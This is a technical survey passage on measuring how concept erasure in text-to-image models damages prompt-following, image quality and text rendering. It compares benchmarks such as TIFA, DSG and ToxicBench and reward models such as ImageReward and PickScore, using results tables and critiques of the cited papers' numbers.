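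Some of these questions are bad, so UnifiedQA, a model that answers questions about text, filters them. It sees the prompt but not the image, and answers each question twice, once with the choices and once without. A question is kept if the multiple-choice answer matches GPT-3's answer and the free answer has a word-level F1 above 0.7 when compared with it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the free answer's words that are in GPT-3's answer and the share of the words in GPT-3's answer that are in the free answer. If GPT-3's answer is "green" and UnifiedQA's free answer is "light green", the two shares are 1/2 and 1, so F1 is 0.67 and the question is removed.

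The filter is fairly strict. For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, with "beach" as the expected answer one time and "ocean" the other. UnifiedQA gives the same free answer both times, so at most one of the two can pass. Hu and colleagues had people check 1,000 questions that passed the filter, and only 7 were unreasonable.

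The VQA model then answers the remaining $N$ questions from the image. If $A_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$ and $A_i^{\text{VQA}}$ is the model's answer, the score for an image $I$ and prompt $T$ is

$$\text{faithfulness}(T, I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[A_i^{\text{VQA}} = A_i\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Most of the VQA models that Hu and colleagues tested were not trained on multiple-choice questions. These models answer freely, and a text-similarity model picks the closest choice.

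This procedure would give about eight questions for the green banana and the brown dog. The table gives scores for two faulty images, one with the colours swapped and one with no dog.

| Question | Expected answer | Brown banana, green dog | Green banana, no dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a banana? | yes | yes | yes |
| What fruit is in the picture? | banana | banana | banana |
| Is the banana green? | yes | no | yes |
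| What colour is the banana? | green | brown | green |
| Is there a dog? | yes | yes | no |
| What animal is in the picture? | dog | dog | unclear |
| Is the dog brown? | yes | no | unclear |
| What colour is the dog? | brown | green | unclear |
| **Score** | | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/8 to 7/8 |

Swapping the colours might barely change the CLIP score, but it halves the TIFA score, and the individual answers show which questions failed. The image with no dog is a problem because its TIFA score depends on how the VQA model handles questions about an animal that isn't there.

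TIFA also gives partial credit, unlike GenEval. A yellow banana beside a brown dog would get 0.75, although the image is wrong. Small differences in TIFA scores are therefore more serious than they look. The benchmark has 6.3 questions per prompt on average, so a model that made one mistake in every image would still score about 0.84. Yousaf and colleagues found that DES lowers Stable Diffusion 1.4's score from 76.3 to 71.6 (out of 100), which is roughly one more wrong answer in every three or four images.

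### What the benchmark contains

TIFA v1.0 is a fixed set of 4,081 prompts with 25,829 questions already written and filtered, so every model gets the same ones. About half of the prompts (2,000) are COCO captions. The rest come from the earlier collections DrawBench, PartiPrompts and PaintSkill, and include scenes that no photograph shows, such as "a blue apple". Models score higher on the COCO captions, so damage to composition from an erasure may show up more clearly in the other half. The two halves are therefore worth reporting separately, as Hu and colleagues did.

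| Category | Questions | Category | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 7,854 | Colour | 1,743 |
| Animal or human | 3,501 | Counting | 986 |
| Attribute | 3,399 | Food | 911 |
| Activity | 2,851 | Material | 209 |
| Spatial | 2,265 | Other (mostly art terms) | 201 |
| Location | 1,840 | Shape | 69 |

The smaller categories have too few questions to interpret on their own. In Yousaf and colleagues' results, RECE appears to improve shape from 58.0 to 66.7, but with 69 questions that is a difference of six answers. The counting scores are much safer to interpret because they come from nearly a thousand questions.

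A full run needs 4,081 images per model at one image per prompt, the setting Yousaf and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues measured about a quarter of a second per question for their recommended VQA model, so answering all the questions takes just under two hours on one GPU. For testers who want other prompts, such as two-object colour prompts, Hu and colleagues also released a version of LLaMA 2 that they trained to write the questions. The tester should generate the questions once and use the same list for the base model and the erased one.

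### How far to trust the VQA model

To validate TIFA, Hu and colleagues used 800 images, made by five models from 160 of the prompts. Two people rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 to 5. TIFA's correlation with the ratings (Spearman's, where 1 means identical rankings) was 0.60 with the best VQA model, compared with 0.33 for CLIP score. This is clearly better but still moderate, and none of the five models had had a concept erased.

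The choice of VQA model makes a considerable difference. Hu and colleagues had people answer 1,029 of the benchmark's questions by looking at the images, then compared the answers of five VQA models with the human answers.

| VQA model | Answers matching people's | Correlation with the score from people's answers | Correlation with people's 1–5 ratings | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
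| ViLT | 76.1% | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| OFA | 77.1% | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| GIT | 79.1% | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| BLIP-2 | 81.0% | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| mPLUG | 84.5% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Hu and colleagues chose mPLUG as the default, but even its answers differ from people's on about one question in six. They report that more than three quarters of mPLUG's wrong answers are caused by errors in the image. This figure excludes the opposite error, where the image is wrong and the VQA model gives the expected answer anyway. That error matters more for erasure because it hides damage. It is also likely because the expected answer to the standard yes/no questions is always "yes", so a VQA model that leans towards "yes" will pass images it shouldn't.

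A simple model shows what this does to a before-and-after comparison. Suppose an image really satisfies a share $q$ of its questions. The VQA model gives the expected answer with probability $h$ when the image is right and with probability $f$ when it is wrong. The expected score is then

$$S = hq + f(1 - q) = f + (h - f)\,q$$

so a true loss of $\Delta$ appears as a loss of $(h - f)\Delta$. Say an erasure lowers $q$ from 0.80 to 0.70. A good VQA model with $h = 0.95$ and $f = 0.15$ reports a fall from 0.79 to 0.71. A worse one with $h = 0.85$ and $f = 0.35$ reports 0.75 and 0.70, for exactly the same images. A weak VQA model therefore makes an erasure look gentler, and a score below 100 doesn't mean much by itself. Even the real photographs behind the COCO captions don't get full marks.

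The formula assumes that $h$ and $f$ are the same for both models' images, which may be false if the erasure changes how the images look. Hu and colleagues warn that VQA models may do badly on anime and abstract art. If an erased model draws flatter or more distorted pictures, the VQA model may miss things that are there, and the measured loss will be too large.

In July 2026, Yousaf and colleagues replaced the older VQA models with one they call Qwen-3-32B, arguing that recent multimodal models reason better about images. (The Qwen3 model of that name reads only text, so they presumably used its vision-language counterpart.) The change is probably an improvement, but they don't report BLIP-2 or mPLUG scores for the same images, so we can't tell how much of any difference from earlier TIFA results comes from the new VQA model. Hu and colleagues found that their five VQA models ranked image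 generators similarly, with correlations above 0.6 between every pair. Comparisons within Yousaf and colleagues' table should be sound because the same VQA model scored everything, but it isn't sound to subtract one of their scores from a score in another paper.

A practical check is to save the images and score them with two VQA models. If counting scores drop under both, for example, the loss is probably real. If they drop under only one, someone needs to look at the images where the two models disagree.

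### Questions that depend on each other

The question "Is the dog brown?" makes sense only if the image contains a dog. The TIFA formula counts it like any other question, so the image with no dog in the earlier table could get up to three marks for the dog's species and colour. Of the 12 questions that GPT-3 wrote for the wet dog on the beach, six assume that the dog exists, including "Is the dog wet or dry?". If the image shows an empty beach, a VQA model that must choose between "wet" and "dry" will give the expected answer about half the time.

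Hu and colleagues gave the people who answered the questions an extra option, "None of the above". They also told the people who rated images from 1 to 5 that if an object is missing, its attributes, activities and relations are lost too. So the human ratings used to validate TIFA follow a rule that the TIFA formula doesn't contain.

This is a serious weakness for testing erasure, because some erased models, including AdvUnlearn, often leave objects out. An image that lacks an object should fail every question about that object, but it may fail only some of them, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

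Hu also worked on Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG, 2024), which repairs this. The language model breaks the prompt into single facts, writes one yes/no question for each, and records which questions depend on which. For the banana and the dog there are four:

1. Is there a banana?
2. Is the banana green? (depends on 1)
3. Is there a dog?
4. Is the dog brown? (depends on 3)

If the answer to question 3 is "no", question 4 scores zero whatever the VQA model would have answered, so the image with no dog now always gets 2/4. DSG also avoids asking about the same fact twice, whereas TIFA repeats questions about a fact by design.

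Because of the repair, a model that leaves out dogs will lose DSG marks for colour as well as for objects, even if every dog it does draw is the right colour. As with GenEval, the tester can measure colour separately by looking only at images that contain the object.

### VQAScore and Gecko

Unlike the earlier TIFA, VQAScore puts the whole prompt into a single question, roughly "Does this figure show 'a green banana and a brown dog'?", and takes the probability that a multimodal model answers "yes" as the score. No language model writes questions, so there are none to filter and none that depend on each other. However, the score doesn't show which part of the prompt the image fails to match. The method also relies heavily on the model's ability to check several requirements at once. BLIP-VQA was weak at this, but VQAScore uses a considerably stronger model.

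Gecko still asks separate questions, but its language model has to cover every important word in the prompt, and another model removes questions about things the prompt never mentions. Like Soft-TIFA in GenEval 2, Gecko scores answers using the VQA model's probabilities instead of counting each one as right or wrong.

In an erasure test, VQAScore is a quick way to check whether prompt-following has dropped at all, but finding out which skill has suffered requires separate questions.

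### When the prompt names the erased concept

All the tests so far use prompts that don't mention the erased concept. Question answering also works with prompts that do, because the tester can leave out questions about the concept and ask only whether the rest of the scene is in the image. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls this selective alignment. One of its prompts, for a model with the video game character Sonic erased, describes him in sunglasses on a rock, looking out over a calm lake where a fish is swimming. A language model picks out the physical things other than Sonic (the sunglasses, rock, lake and fish) and writes a question about each. A vision-language model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

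The benchmark uses 1,000 prompts for each of 30 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles and ten cartoon or game characters. Moon and colleagues left out nudity, violence and disturbing content because such concepts tend to influence the whole prompt. They also left out everyday objects because they consider erasing something as general as "car" unrealistic.

The evaluation covered seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of which are new to this report. AC fine-tunes the model so that the target prompt gives the same output as an anchor such as "animated character", and SA (Selective Amnesia) uses techniques from continual learning. The target column in the table gives the share of images that still show the target, averaged over the three kinds of concept.

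| Model | Target still appears | Selective alignment | Celebrities | Styles | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.650 | 0.564 | 0.555 | 0.570 | 0.566 |
| AC | 0.255 | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.602 | 0.613 |
| UCE | 0.133 | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.601 | 0.553 |
| SLD | 0.191 | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.558 | 0.573 |
| MACE | 0.083 | 0.566 | 0.544 | 0.560 | 0.594 |
| ESD | 0.077 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.548 |
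| SA | 0.121 | 0.508 | 0.482 | 0.516 | 0.525 |
| RECELER | 0.024 | 0.497 | 0.470 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

RECELER removes the target most thoroughly but keeps the least of the rest of the prompt. AC does the opposite, and even scores higher than the base model. Moon and colleagues suggest that this is because the base model also has to draw the target, such as Sonic alongside the fish, and image models get worse as the number of things in a scene grows.

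This is plausible for characters and celebrities, but it doesn't explain the styles. A prompt in the style of Paul Cézanne includes a jug, some rosemary and a book, and removing the style doesn't remove any of these objects. Yet the scores for AC and UCE both rise there from 0.570 to about 0.60. The vision-language model may recognise a jug more easily in a plain picture than in a painted one, in which case part of the gain comes from the judge.

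AC's choice of anchor may also help. One prompt in the benchmark describes Pikachu in a knight's armour, holding a sword. If a method replaces Pikachu with "animated character", the image still has a character to wear the armour, whereas steering away from Pikachu without providing a substitute may remove the armour and sword too.

All this makes the base model's score a poor reference point. An erased model that scores 0.564 may still have lost some abilities, because its scene was easier to draw. A fairer baseline would be the base model's score on the same prompts with the target's name replaced by an anchor, for example "an animated character sporting a pair of sunglasses". If the erased model scored below this baseline, the difference would be a real loss.

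Selective alignment also checks only whether things are present. A prompt about the singer Ariana Grande in "a sleek black jumpsuit" produces a question about the jumpsuit but not about its colour, so a model could get worse at colours, numbers and positions without its score falling. Adding DSG-style attribute questions would fix this. Moon and colleagues separately evaluate prompts that don't contain the target, using reward models such as ImageReward.

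### Concept Score and Total Score

Some erasures target only part of an object and must leave the rest intact. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tests this by removing the Nike logo from shoes, the Coca-Cola logo from bottles and the wings from a Pegasus. Its method, also called EraseFlow, fine-tunes the model so that the target prompt leads through the same denoising steps as a safe anchor prompt. The test uses ten prompts written by GPT-4o for each case and ten images per prompt, 300 images in all.

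The Concept Score measures whether the erased part of the prompt is absent from the image. The Total Score also measures whether everything else in the prompt is still there. Like any measure of removal, the Concept Score isn't enough on its own.

| Method | Concept Score | Total Score |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 93.97 | 59.40 |
| DUO | 86.71 | 71.32 |
| SAFREE | 82.54 | 68.57 |
| EraseFlow | 82.24 | 76.01 |
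| MACE | 60.47 | 57.61 |
| UCE | 36.15 | 68.55 |

(DUO is a fine-tuning method based on preferences between images.) ESD shows why the second column is necessary. It removes the target most reliably but has nearly the lowest Total Score, because it also removes too much else. UCE and SAFREE have nearly the same Total Score, about 68.6, although SAFREE removes the target far more often. UCE must therefore keep more of the rest of the scene, but the Total Score doesn't show this difference. Reporting removal and survival separately, as Moon and colleagues do, is more useful.

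Another table in the same paper swaps the Concept Scores of MACE and UCE and puts EraseFlow at 83.24. Kusumba and colleagues claim a gain of 5.31% over the previous best Total Score, but their own numbers give 4.7 points, or 6.6%. They name Gecko as their scorer but cite a text-embedding model with the same name. They probably mean the question-answering method, since a text-embedding model can't look at an image. The base model gets a Concept Score of 31.66, so either it often leaves out the logo or the wings even before any erasure, or the scorer often fails to see them. The table gives no Total Score for the base model, so we can't tell from it how much of the scene the erased models lost.

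## Scoring images with models of human preference

GenEval and TIFA check what an image contains, but not how well the model drew it. Reward models help measure this by giving each image a single score, which should be higher for images people would choose over others for the same prompt. The best known are ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score).

### How human choices become a score

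The training data consist of a large number of small contests. A person sees a prompt and two images generated from it, and picks the better one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, give the standard pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(i_c, t) - s(i_r, t)}{T}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

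Here $t$ is the prompt, $i_c$ the image the person chose, $i_r$ the image they rejected and $s$ the model's score for an image. $T$ is a constant that sets the scale of the scores.

Suppose someone prefers a picture of a green banana and a brown dog to one with the colours swapped, and the untrained model scores the two images 1.0 and 0.2. With $T = 1$, $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, $\sigma(-0.8)$ would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores of chosen images and lowering those of rejected ones. This way of turning scores into probabilities is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from match results.

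The reward models differ mainly in which network they start from and whose choices they learn from. PickScore is CLIP fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic, an open dataset of users' preferences. HPS v2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP, while ImageReward starts from BLIP, a related model of images and text. HPS v3 replaces CLIP with a multimodal language model and estimates how uncertain each score is.

### What a score means

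Once a reward model is trained, the difference between two scores gives the probability that people prefer one image to the other:

$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \mid t) = \sigma\big(s(i_1, t) - s(i_2, t)\big)$$

This formula and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would leave the loss and every predicted preference unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that an image is worthless or average.

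Percentage changes in ImageReward are meaningless because they depend on where the scale's zero is set. In the results below, ESD lowers the average ImageReward from 0.172 to −0.082, a loss of 148%. If 1 were added to every score, the same loss would be 22%. The difference is −0.254 in both cases, so it is the right number to report.

A reward model's training loss compares only images for the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the loss. The reward model may therefore give higher scores to images of sunsets than to images of car parks, whichever image model generated them. Two image models' average scores are comparable only if both models received the same prompts and their images were scored by the same reward model. PickScore multiplies a CLIP similarity by a large constant, so its averages are around 21, while ImageReward's are close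 to 0.

### Reward scores in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

Moon and colleagues used ImageReward and PickScore to test general alignment, or how well an erased model follows prompts unrelated to the erased concept. They generated images for 30,000 COCO captions with each erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For celebrities, styles and characters, they made a separate model for each of the 30 concepts. For unsafe content, they made one model per method that erased nudity, violence and disturbing content together. The average in the table gives the four categories equal weight.

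| Model | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Unsafe content | Average ImageReward | Difference from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 | |
| UCE | 0.211 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 0.190 | 0.193 | +0.021 |
| AC | 0.102 | 0.161 | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.127 | −0.045 |
| SLD | 0.059 | 0.051 | 0.089 | 0.107 | 0.077 | −0.095 |
| RECELER | 0.053 | 0.012 | 0.026 | −0.066 | 0.006 | −0.166 |
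| ESD | −0.014 | −0.017 | −0.011 | −0.284 | −0.082 | −0.254 |
| SA | −0.197 | −0.281 | −0.028 | −0.781 | −0.322 | −0.494 |
| MACE | 0.010 | 0.022 | −0.007 | −1.403 | −0.345 | −0.517 |

Under the probability formula with $T = 1$, people would prefer ESD's image to the base model's about 44% of the time. For MACE after the erasure of unsafe content, where the difference is −1.575, the figure is about 17%. Both percentages are approximate because the formula applies to single pairs of images, not to averages.

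MACE ranks last only because of unsafe content. Without that category its average would be 0.008, fifth of the seven methods and ahead of ESD and SA. Erasing a single name with MACE lowers the score about as much as with RECELER, so the overall ranking is misleading for anyone who wants to erase a celebrity.

AC loses more on celebrities than on styles, probably because its celebrity erasure was stronger. Moon and colleagues increased AC's training steps and learning rate for celebrities, and the target then appeared in only 2% of the images, compared with 41% after AC's style erasures.

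The RECELER row probably contains a small error. Its results for SpongeBob and Stitch are almost identical to SA's on ImageReward, PickScore and FID, and they are far worse than RECELER's results for the other eight characters. If they were copied from SA by mistake, RECELER's true average is about 0.01, which doesn't change its rank.

UCE's gain is more puzzling, because editing a model to remove a concept shouldn't make it better at unrelated captions. The gain is fairly consistent, with 24 of UCE's 30 single-concept models scoring above the base model. But on PickScore, for the same captions, only 17 of the 30 score above the base model's 21.475, and UCE's averages for the three categories are all within 0.03 of it. The safest conclusion is that erasing a single name with UCE does no damage that is detectable with either reward model.

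The two reward models contradict each other more clearly on unsafe content:

| Model, unsafe content erased | ImageReward, difference from base | PickScore, difference from base |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | +0.018 | −0.171 |
| SLD | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| AC | −0.056 | −0.199 |
| RECELER | −0.238 | −0.211 |
| ESD | −0.456 | −0.562 |
| MACE | −1.575 | −1.913 |
| SA | −0.953 | −1.936 |

ImageReward scores UCE above SLD, while PickScore scores SLD above UCE. Both show much more damage from ESD, SA and MACE than from the other methods. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 therefore depend on which reward model the tester chose, but differences of 0.5 or more probably don't.

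### Why UCE does well in one study and badly in another

Chen and colleagues also measured ImageReward after erasing unsafe content, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 10,000 COCO captions. UCE scored −0.76 and MACE −1.88. MACE did badly in both studies, but UCE was the best method in the other study and one of the worst in this one.

The gap of almost a full point is explained by how much each study asked UCE to erase. The models and captions also differ, but too slightly to account for it. Moon and colleagues used UCE to erase a single name per model in most cases. Chen and colleagues used it to erase 14 keywords together: four about nudity, five about violence and five about horror. These include "seductive", "fight", "corpse", "distorted face" and "human flesh".

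Their results provide a check, because they also erased each theme separately, once with a short list of keywords and once with a longer one. The model, captions and reward model are the same throughout the table, so only the erased words vary.

| Erased theme | Keywords | UCE | ESD-u | ESD-x | SLD (medium strength) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Violence | 2 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
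| Horror | 2 | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Nudity | 4 | 0.10 | −0.13 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Violence | 5 | 0.02 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Horror | 5 | 0.02 | −0.24 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| All three | 14 | −0.76 | −0.30 | −0.17 | 0.02 |

Chen and colleagues don't report an ImageReward for the unedited model, but it is probably about 0.1, because SPM, which removed little unsafe content in any of the six single-theme settings, scored between 0.09 and 0.11 in all of them. On that estimate, UCE scores slightly above the base model with one or two keywords, as in Moon and colleagues' results, and slightly below it with five, then drops sharply with 14. The other methods' scores also tend to fall as the keyword list grows, but much more gradually.

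The number of keywords can't be the whole explanation. In the UCE paper, erasing 100 artists lowered the CLIP score by about 4%, while erasing the 14 unsafe keywords lowered it by about 10%, if we again use SPM as a stand-in for the base model. The meaning of the words probably matters too, because an artist's name rarely has anything to do with an ordinary caption, but "fight", "distorted face" and "human flesh" are close to many captions about people. We can't separate the two effects using Chen and colleagues' table, because the longer lists also contain broader words.

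Moon and colleagues' unsafe-content model is harder to fit into this account, since UCE had to erase three themes and still had an ImageReward of 0.190. They write that they kept UCE's original training settings, but they don't list the words they erased. UCE kept its ImageReward because it erased almost nothing. Unsafe content still appeared in 60.3% of the images, compared with 64.7% for the base model, and nudity appeared in 51.4%, compared with 51.5%. The edit did do some damage as measured by PickScore, since this model's 21.304 is lower than the score of any of UCE's 30 single-concept models.

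MACE's scores also fall as more is erased, from a lower starting point. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it scored about 0.01 after losing a single celebrity, between −0.53 and −0.79 after losing one unsafe theme, and −1.88 after losing all 14 keywords. Moon and colleagues trained their own unsafe-content version of MACE on two word lists, its original one and AC's, and it scored −1.403. The drop isn't specific to the reward model, because MACE's CLIP score also fell to 16.39 in Chen and colleagues' 14-keyword test, while SPM's was about 26.3 in the single-theme tests.

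### Comparing methods that erase equally well

The UCE case shows that a reward score means little unless we also know how much the method erased. Chen and colleagues report both figures for nudity. In the next table, the removal figure is the reduction in nude images on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures.

| Method and setting | Nudity removed | ImageReward on COCO captions |
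|---|---|---|
| AC, 200 training images | 47% | 0.11 |
| UCE, 1 keyword | 49% | 0.16 |
| UCE, 4 keywords | 65% | 0.10 |
| MACE, 200 training images | 65% | −0.69 |
| SLD (medium strength), 4 keywords | 67% | 0.10 |
| ESD-u, 1 keyword | 72% | 0.14 |
| SalUn, 200 training images | 81% | −0.09 |
| AdvUnlearn, 1 keyword | 82% | −0.60 |
| SLD (maximum strength), 4 keywords | 97% | −0.04 |
| SalUn, 1,000 training images | 97% | −0.21 |

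UCE, MACE and medium-strength SLD remove about the same amount of nudity, but MACE's ImageReward score is almost 0.8 lower. AdvUnlearn and SalUn with 200 images also remove about the same amount, and AdvUnlearn scores 0.5 lower. AdvUnlearn does even worse on other themes, down to −1.11 for violence. This is consistent with its large losses on prompts that name two objects, but ImageReward alone isn't enough to identify that as the cause.

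With 20 training images, SalUn removes 25% of the nudity and has a preference score of 0.05. With more images, it removes more nudity but its score falls. MACE's score for nudity is −0.69 with either 20 or 200 images, and its removal rate hardly changes.

SLD at maximum strength has the best combination in the table, but Chen and colleagues point out that anyone with the code can switch SLD off. It is also much less robust at lower strengths. Against adversarial prompts for nudity, the medium setting removed 3% of the nude images, compared with 94% at the maximum setting.

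### What reward models judge well

Zhou and colleagues collected the accuracies of several judges on MJ-Bench, a benchmark of image pairs in which the better image is known. The better image follows the prompt more closely in the alignment pairs and has fewer visible defects in the artefact pairs. Some judges give both images nearly the same score, so MJ-Bench reports accuracy with and without these ties. Guessing would give 50% without ties.

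| Judge | Alignment, ties left out | Alignment, ties counted | Artefacts, ties left out | Artefacts, ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 59.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% | 34.4% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 50.9% | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 58.8% | 89.6% | 83.8% |
| HPS v2.1 | 70.1% | 47.3% | 93.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 61.5% | 98.7% | 97.6% |

All three reward models are much better at spotting defects than at judging alignment. They also beat CLIP score by more on defects (13 to 25 points with ties left out) than on alignment (5 to 11 points). The alignment pairs may be difficult, since GPT-4o does no better on them. Even so, a reward model picks the wrong image in about a third of the alignment pairs that it doesn't rate as a tie.

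This suggests that a reward model is most useful in erasure tests for the damage that GenEval and TIFA miss, such as melted faces, smeared textures and pictures that people find ugly. It is much less reliable for missing objects and swapped colours. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that models based on CLIP tend to treat a prompt as a bag of words, so they handle complex relationships between image and text poorly, as CLIP score does with the banana and the dog.

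MJ-Bench also has pairs in which one image is safe and the other isn't. With ties left out, ImageReward scores the safe image higher only 38.7% of the time, HPS v2.1 41.3% and PickScore 42.2%, all worse than guessing. On prompts that invite nudity, a model with nudity erased might therefore get a lower reward because the erasure worked. Neutral prompts such as COCO captions mostly avoid this problem.

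### One number for several kinds of damage

A reward score combines prompt-following, visible defects and taste, and the tester can't separate them afterwards. ESD's difference of −0.254 could mean that the model often leaves out objects, that it draws every object but with slightly worse faces, or that its images have duller colours. These are different problems for someone deciding whether to use the model. Gains and losses can also cancel out, so the score might not change if erasure made images prettier but made the model miscount objects more often. This may partly explain why UCE scores slightly above the base model, although neither study tested it.

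COCO captions add to the problem because they describe everyday scenes and few depend on exact numbers or positions, so a model could get much worse at counting without losing much reward. It makes more sense to run a reward model on the images already generated for GenEval or T2I-CompBench++, which also gives a reward score for each category. If the two-object score falls and the reward for the same images doesn't, the model is probably leaving objects out of pictures that still look fine. If the reward falls while the structured scores hold steady, the damage is more likely to be in how things are drawn, and the next step is to check hands and faces by eye or with an anatomy detector.

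Another option is a reward model that gives separate scores. Zhou and colleagues' LLaVA-Reward adds small trained adapters for alignment, artefacts and safety to a shared multimodal language model. With ties counted, its 4.2-billion-parameter version reaches 66.1% on alignment and 91.1% on artefacts, beating the three older reward models on both. Separate scores could help a tester distinguish visual flaws from a failure to match the prompt, but the alignment score still wouldn't show whether counting or colour had suffered.

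## Testing written text and human bodies

Spelling and anatomy need separate tests, because GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ cover neither and none of TIFA's 12 question categories covers written text. An image of a shop sign that reads "OPFN" still passes a question about whether the image contains a sign.

### Scoring written text

To test writing, a tester asks the model for an image that contains a particular word, runs an optical character recognition (OCR) program on the image, and compares the recognized text with the requested word. The strictest score is exact match, the share of images in which the two are identical. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, gives partial credit. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the recognized text into the requested word, so lower is better.

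Character F1 is more lenient. It is the same measure that TIFA uses to filter its questions, but it compares characters instead of words. If the OCR program finds $r$ characters, the requested word has $n$, and $m$ characters match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{r + n}$$

Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, add an n-gram edit distance, because image models often write far more than the prompt asks for. Most models that receive a request for the word "Newspaper" also draw a page of print. The n-gram version cuts the OCR text into short runs of adjacent words and keeps the lowest edit distance of any run. For a prompt that asks for a sign reading "OPEN", the scores would be:

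| Text in the image | Exact match | Character F1 | Edit distance | N-gram edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| OPFN | no | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| NOPE | no | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| OPEN DAILY 9 TO 5 | no | 0.47 | 13 | 0 |
| TRNEAS | no | 0.40 | 5 | 5 |

If the requested word is "OPEN", character F1 gives "NOPE" a perfect score, at least if it ignores letter order, as Kumar and colleagues' definition seems to. It also gives 0.40 to a meaningless string that shares an E and an N with the target, so a model that can't spell at all will score well above zero. Exact match is the easiest score to interpret for a model that usually spells correctly. For a weaker model, edit distance is more informative, preferably divided by the length of the requested word, since two wrong letters matter more in "OPEN" than in "photographer".

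OCR programs also make mistakes. Kumar and colleagues ran OCR followed by a toxicity classifier on images of offensive words, and missed 9% of those from FLUX and half of those from SDXL, partly because a small spelling error or smudge can make the program fail on a word that people still recognise. An erasure that makes lettering more ornate could therefore lower the score without making the words harder for people to read.

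### Written text after erasure

ToxicBench seems to be the only published test of ordinary writing before and after something like an erasure. It was built by Kumar and colleagues, who wanted to stop image models from writing slurs and insults. The benchmark takes 218 prompt templates from CreativeBench, an earlier text-rendering benchmark, and fills them with offensive words. The templates describe images such as a little panda holding a sign or a photographer in a printed T-shirt. The tester generates each image twice from the same prompt and seed, once with the original model and once with the altered one, and reads the text in both with a program called EasyOCR. Kumar and colleagues also had the altered models write harmless words, and those results are the useful ones here because they measure ordinary writing.

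They tested four methods. Earlier sections describe two of them, ESD and SafeCLIP. AURA, which comes from work on language models, finds the neurons that respond to toxic text and dampens them. Their own method, NSFW-Intervention, trains the text encoder to treat a prompt with an offensive word like one with a similar harmless word.

| Method | Base model | Character F1 (%), before → after | Edit distance, before → after | CLIP score, before → after |
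|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 33.2 → 28.2 | 9.1 → 14.5 | 26.4 → 21.6 |
| SafeCLIP | Stable Diffusion 3 | 90.0 → 65.8 | 2.3 → 4.8 | 91.7 → 91.3 |
| NSFW-Intervention | Stable Diffusion 3 | 90.0 → 60.0 | 2.3 → 7.0 | 91.7 → 91.3 |
| AURA | Stable Diffusion 3 | 90.0 → 57.7 | 2.3 → 7.7 | 91.7 → 91.5 |

ESD appears to do the least damage because of a floor effect. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can barely write, so it had little spelling ability to lose. Kumar and colleagues found its text incoherent both before and after the erasure, and an F1 of 33% is below the score of "TRNEAS" in the example above. Since most erasure research uses this model, writing tests can't detect a loss in most erased models.

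On Stable Diffusion 3, all three methods do substantial damage, and CLIP score falls by less than half a point each time. (The two base models' CLIP scores are so far apart that they must be on different scales.)

These results are probably noisy. In Kumar and colleagues' search for the best training settings, every average edit distance is a multiple of 0.05, as averages over 20 images would be. One setting in that search has an F1 of 100% on harmless words, above the unedited model's 90%, and training a model to avoid slurs is unlikely to have improved its spelling. Losses of 24 to 32 points are probably real, but the order of the three methods could easily change with more images. The n-gram distances for SafeCLIP also contain an error, since the value falls from 1.70 to 1.05 but the table lists an increase of 2.75.

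The results of this test are hard to generalise to ordinary erasure for two reasons. First, AURA and NSFW-Intervention targeted offensive writing, which is much closer to harmless writing than nudity or a painter's style is. SafeCLIP is a better guide, because its training data are unsafe images and captions in general. Second, Stable Diffusion 3 normally has a third text encoder, T5, which Kumar and colleagues left out when they tested their own method. The unedited model's scores are the same in all three rows, so they probably left it out of the other tests too. A complete Stable Diffusion 3 might lose less, because an unedited T5 could still pass the spelling on to the rest of the model.

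Before any concept is erased, FLUX has an F1 of 99% on harmless words, DeepFloyd IF 84% and SDXL only 44%, so SDXL is not a good base model for this test either. AURA lowered FLUX's score on harmless words by just 3 points, but it lowered the score on offensive words by less than 2 points, so it had hardly changed the model.

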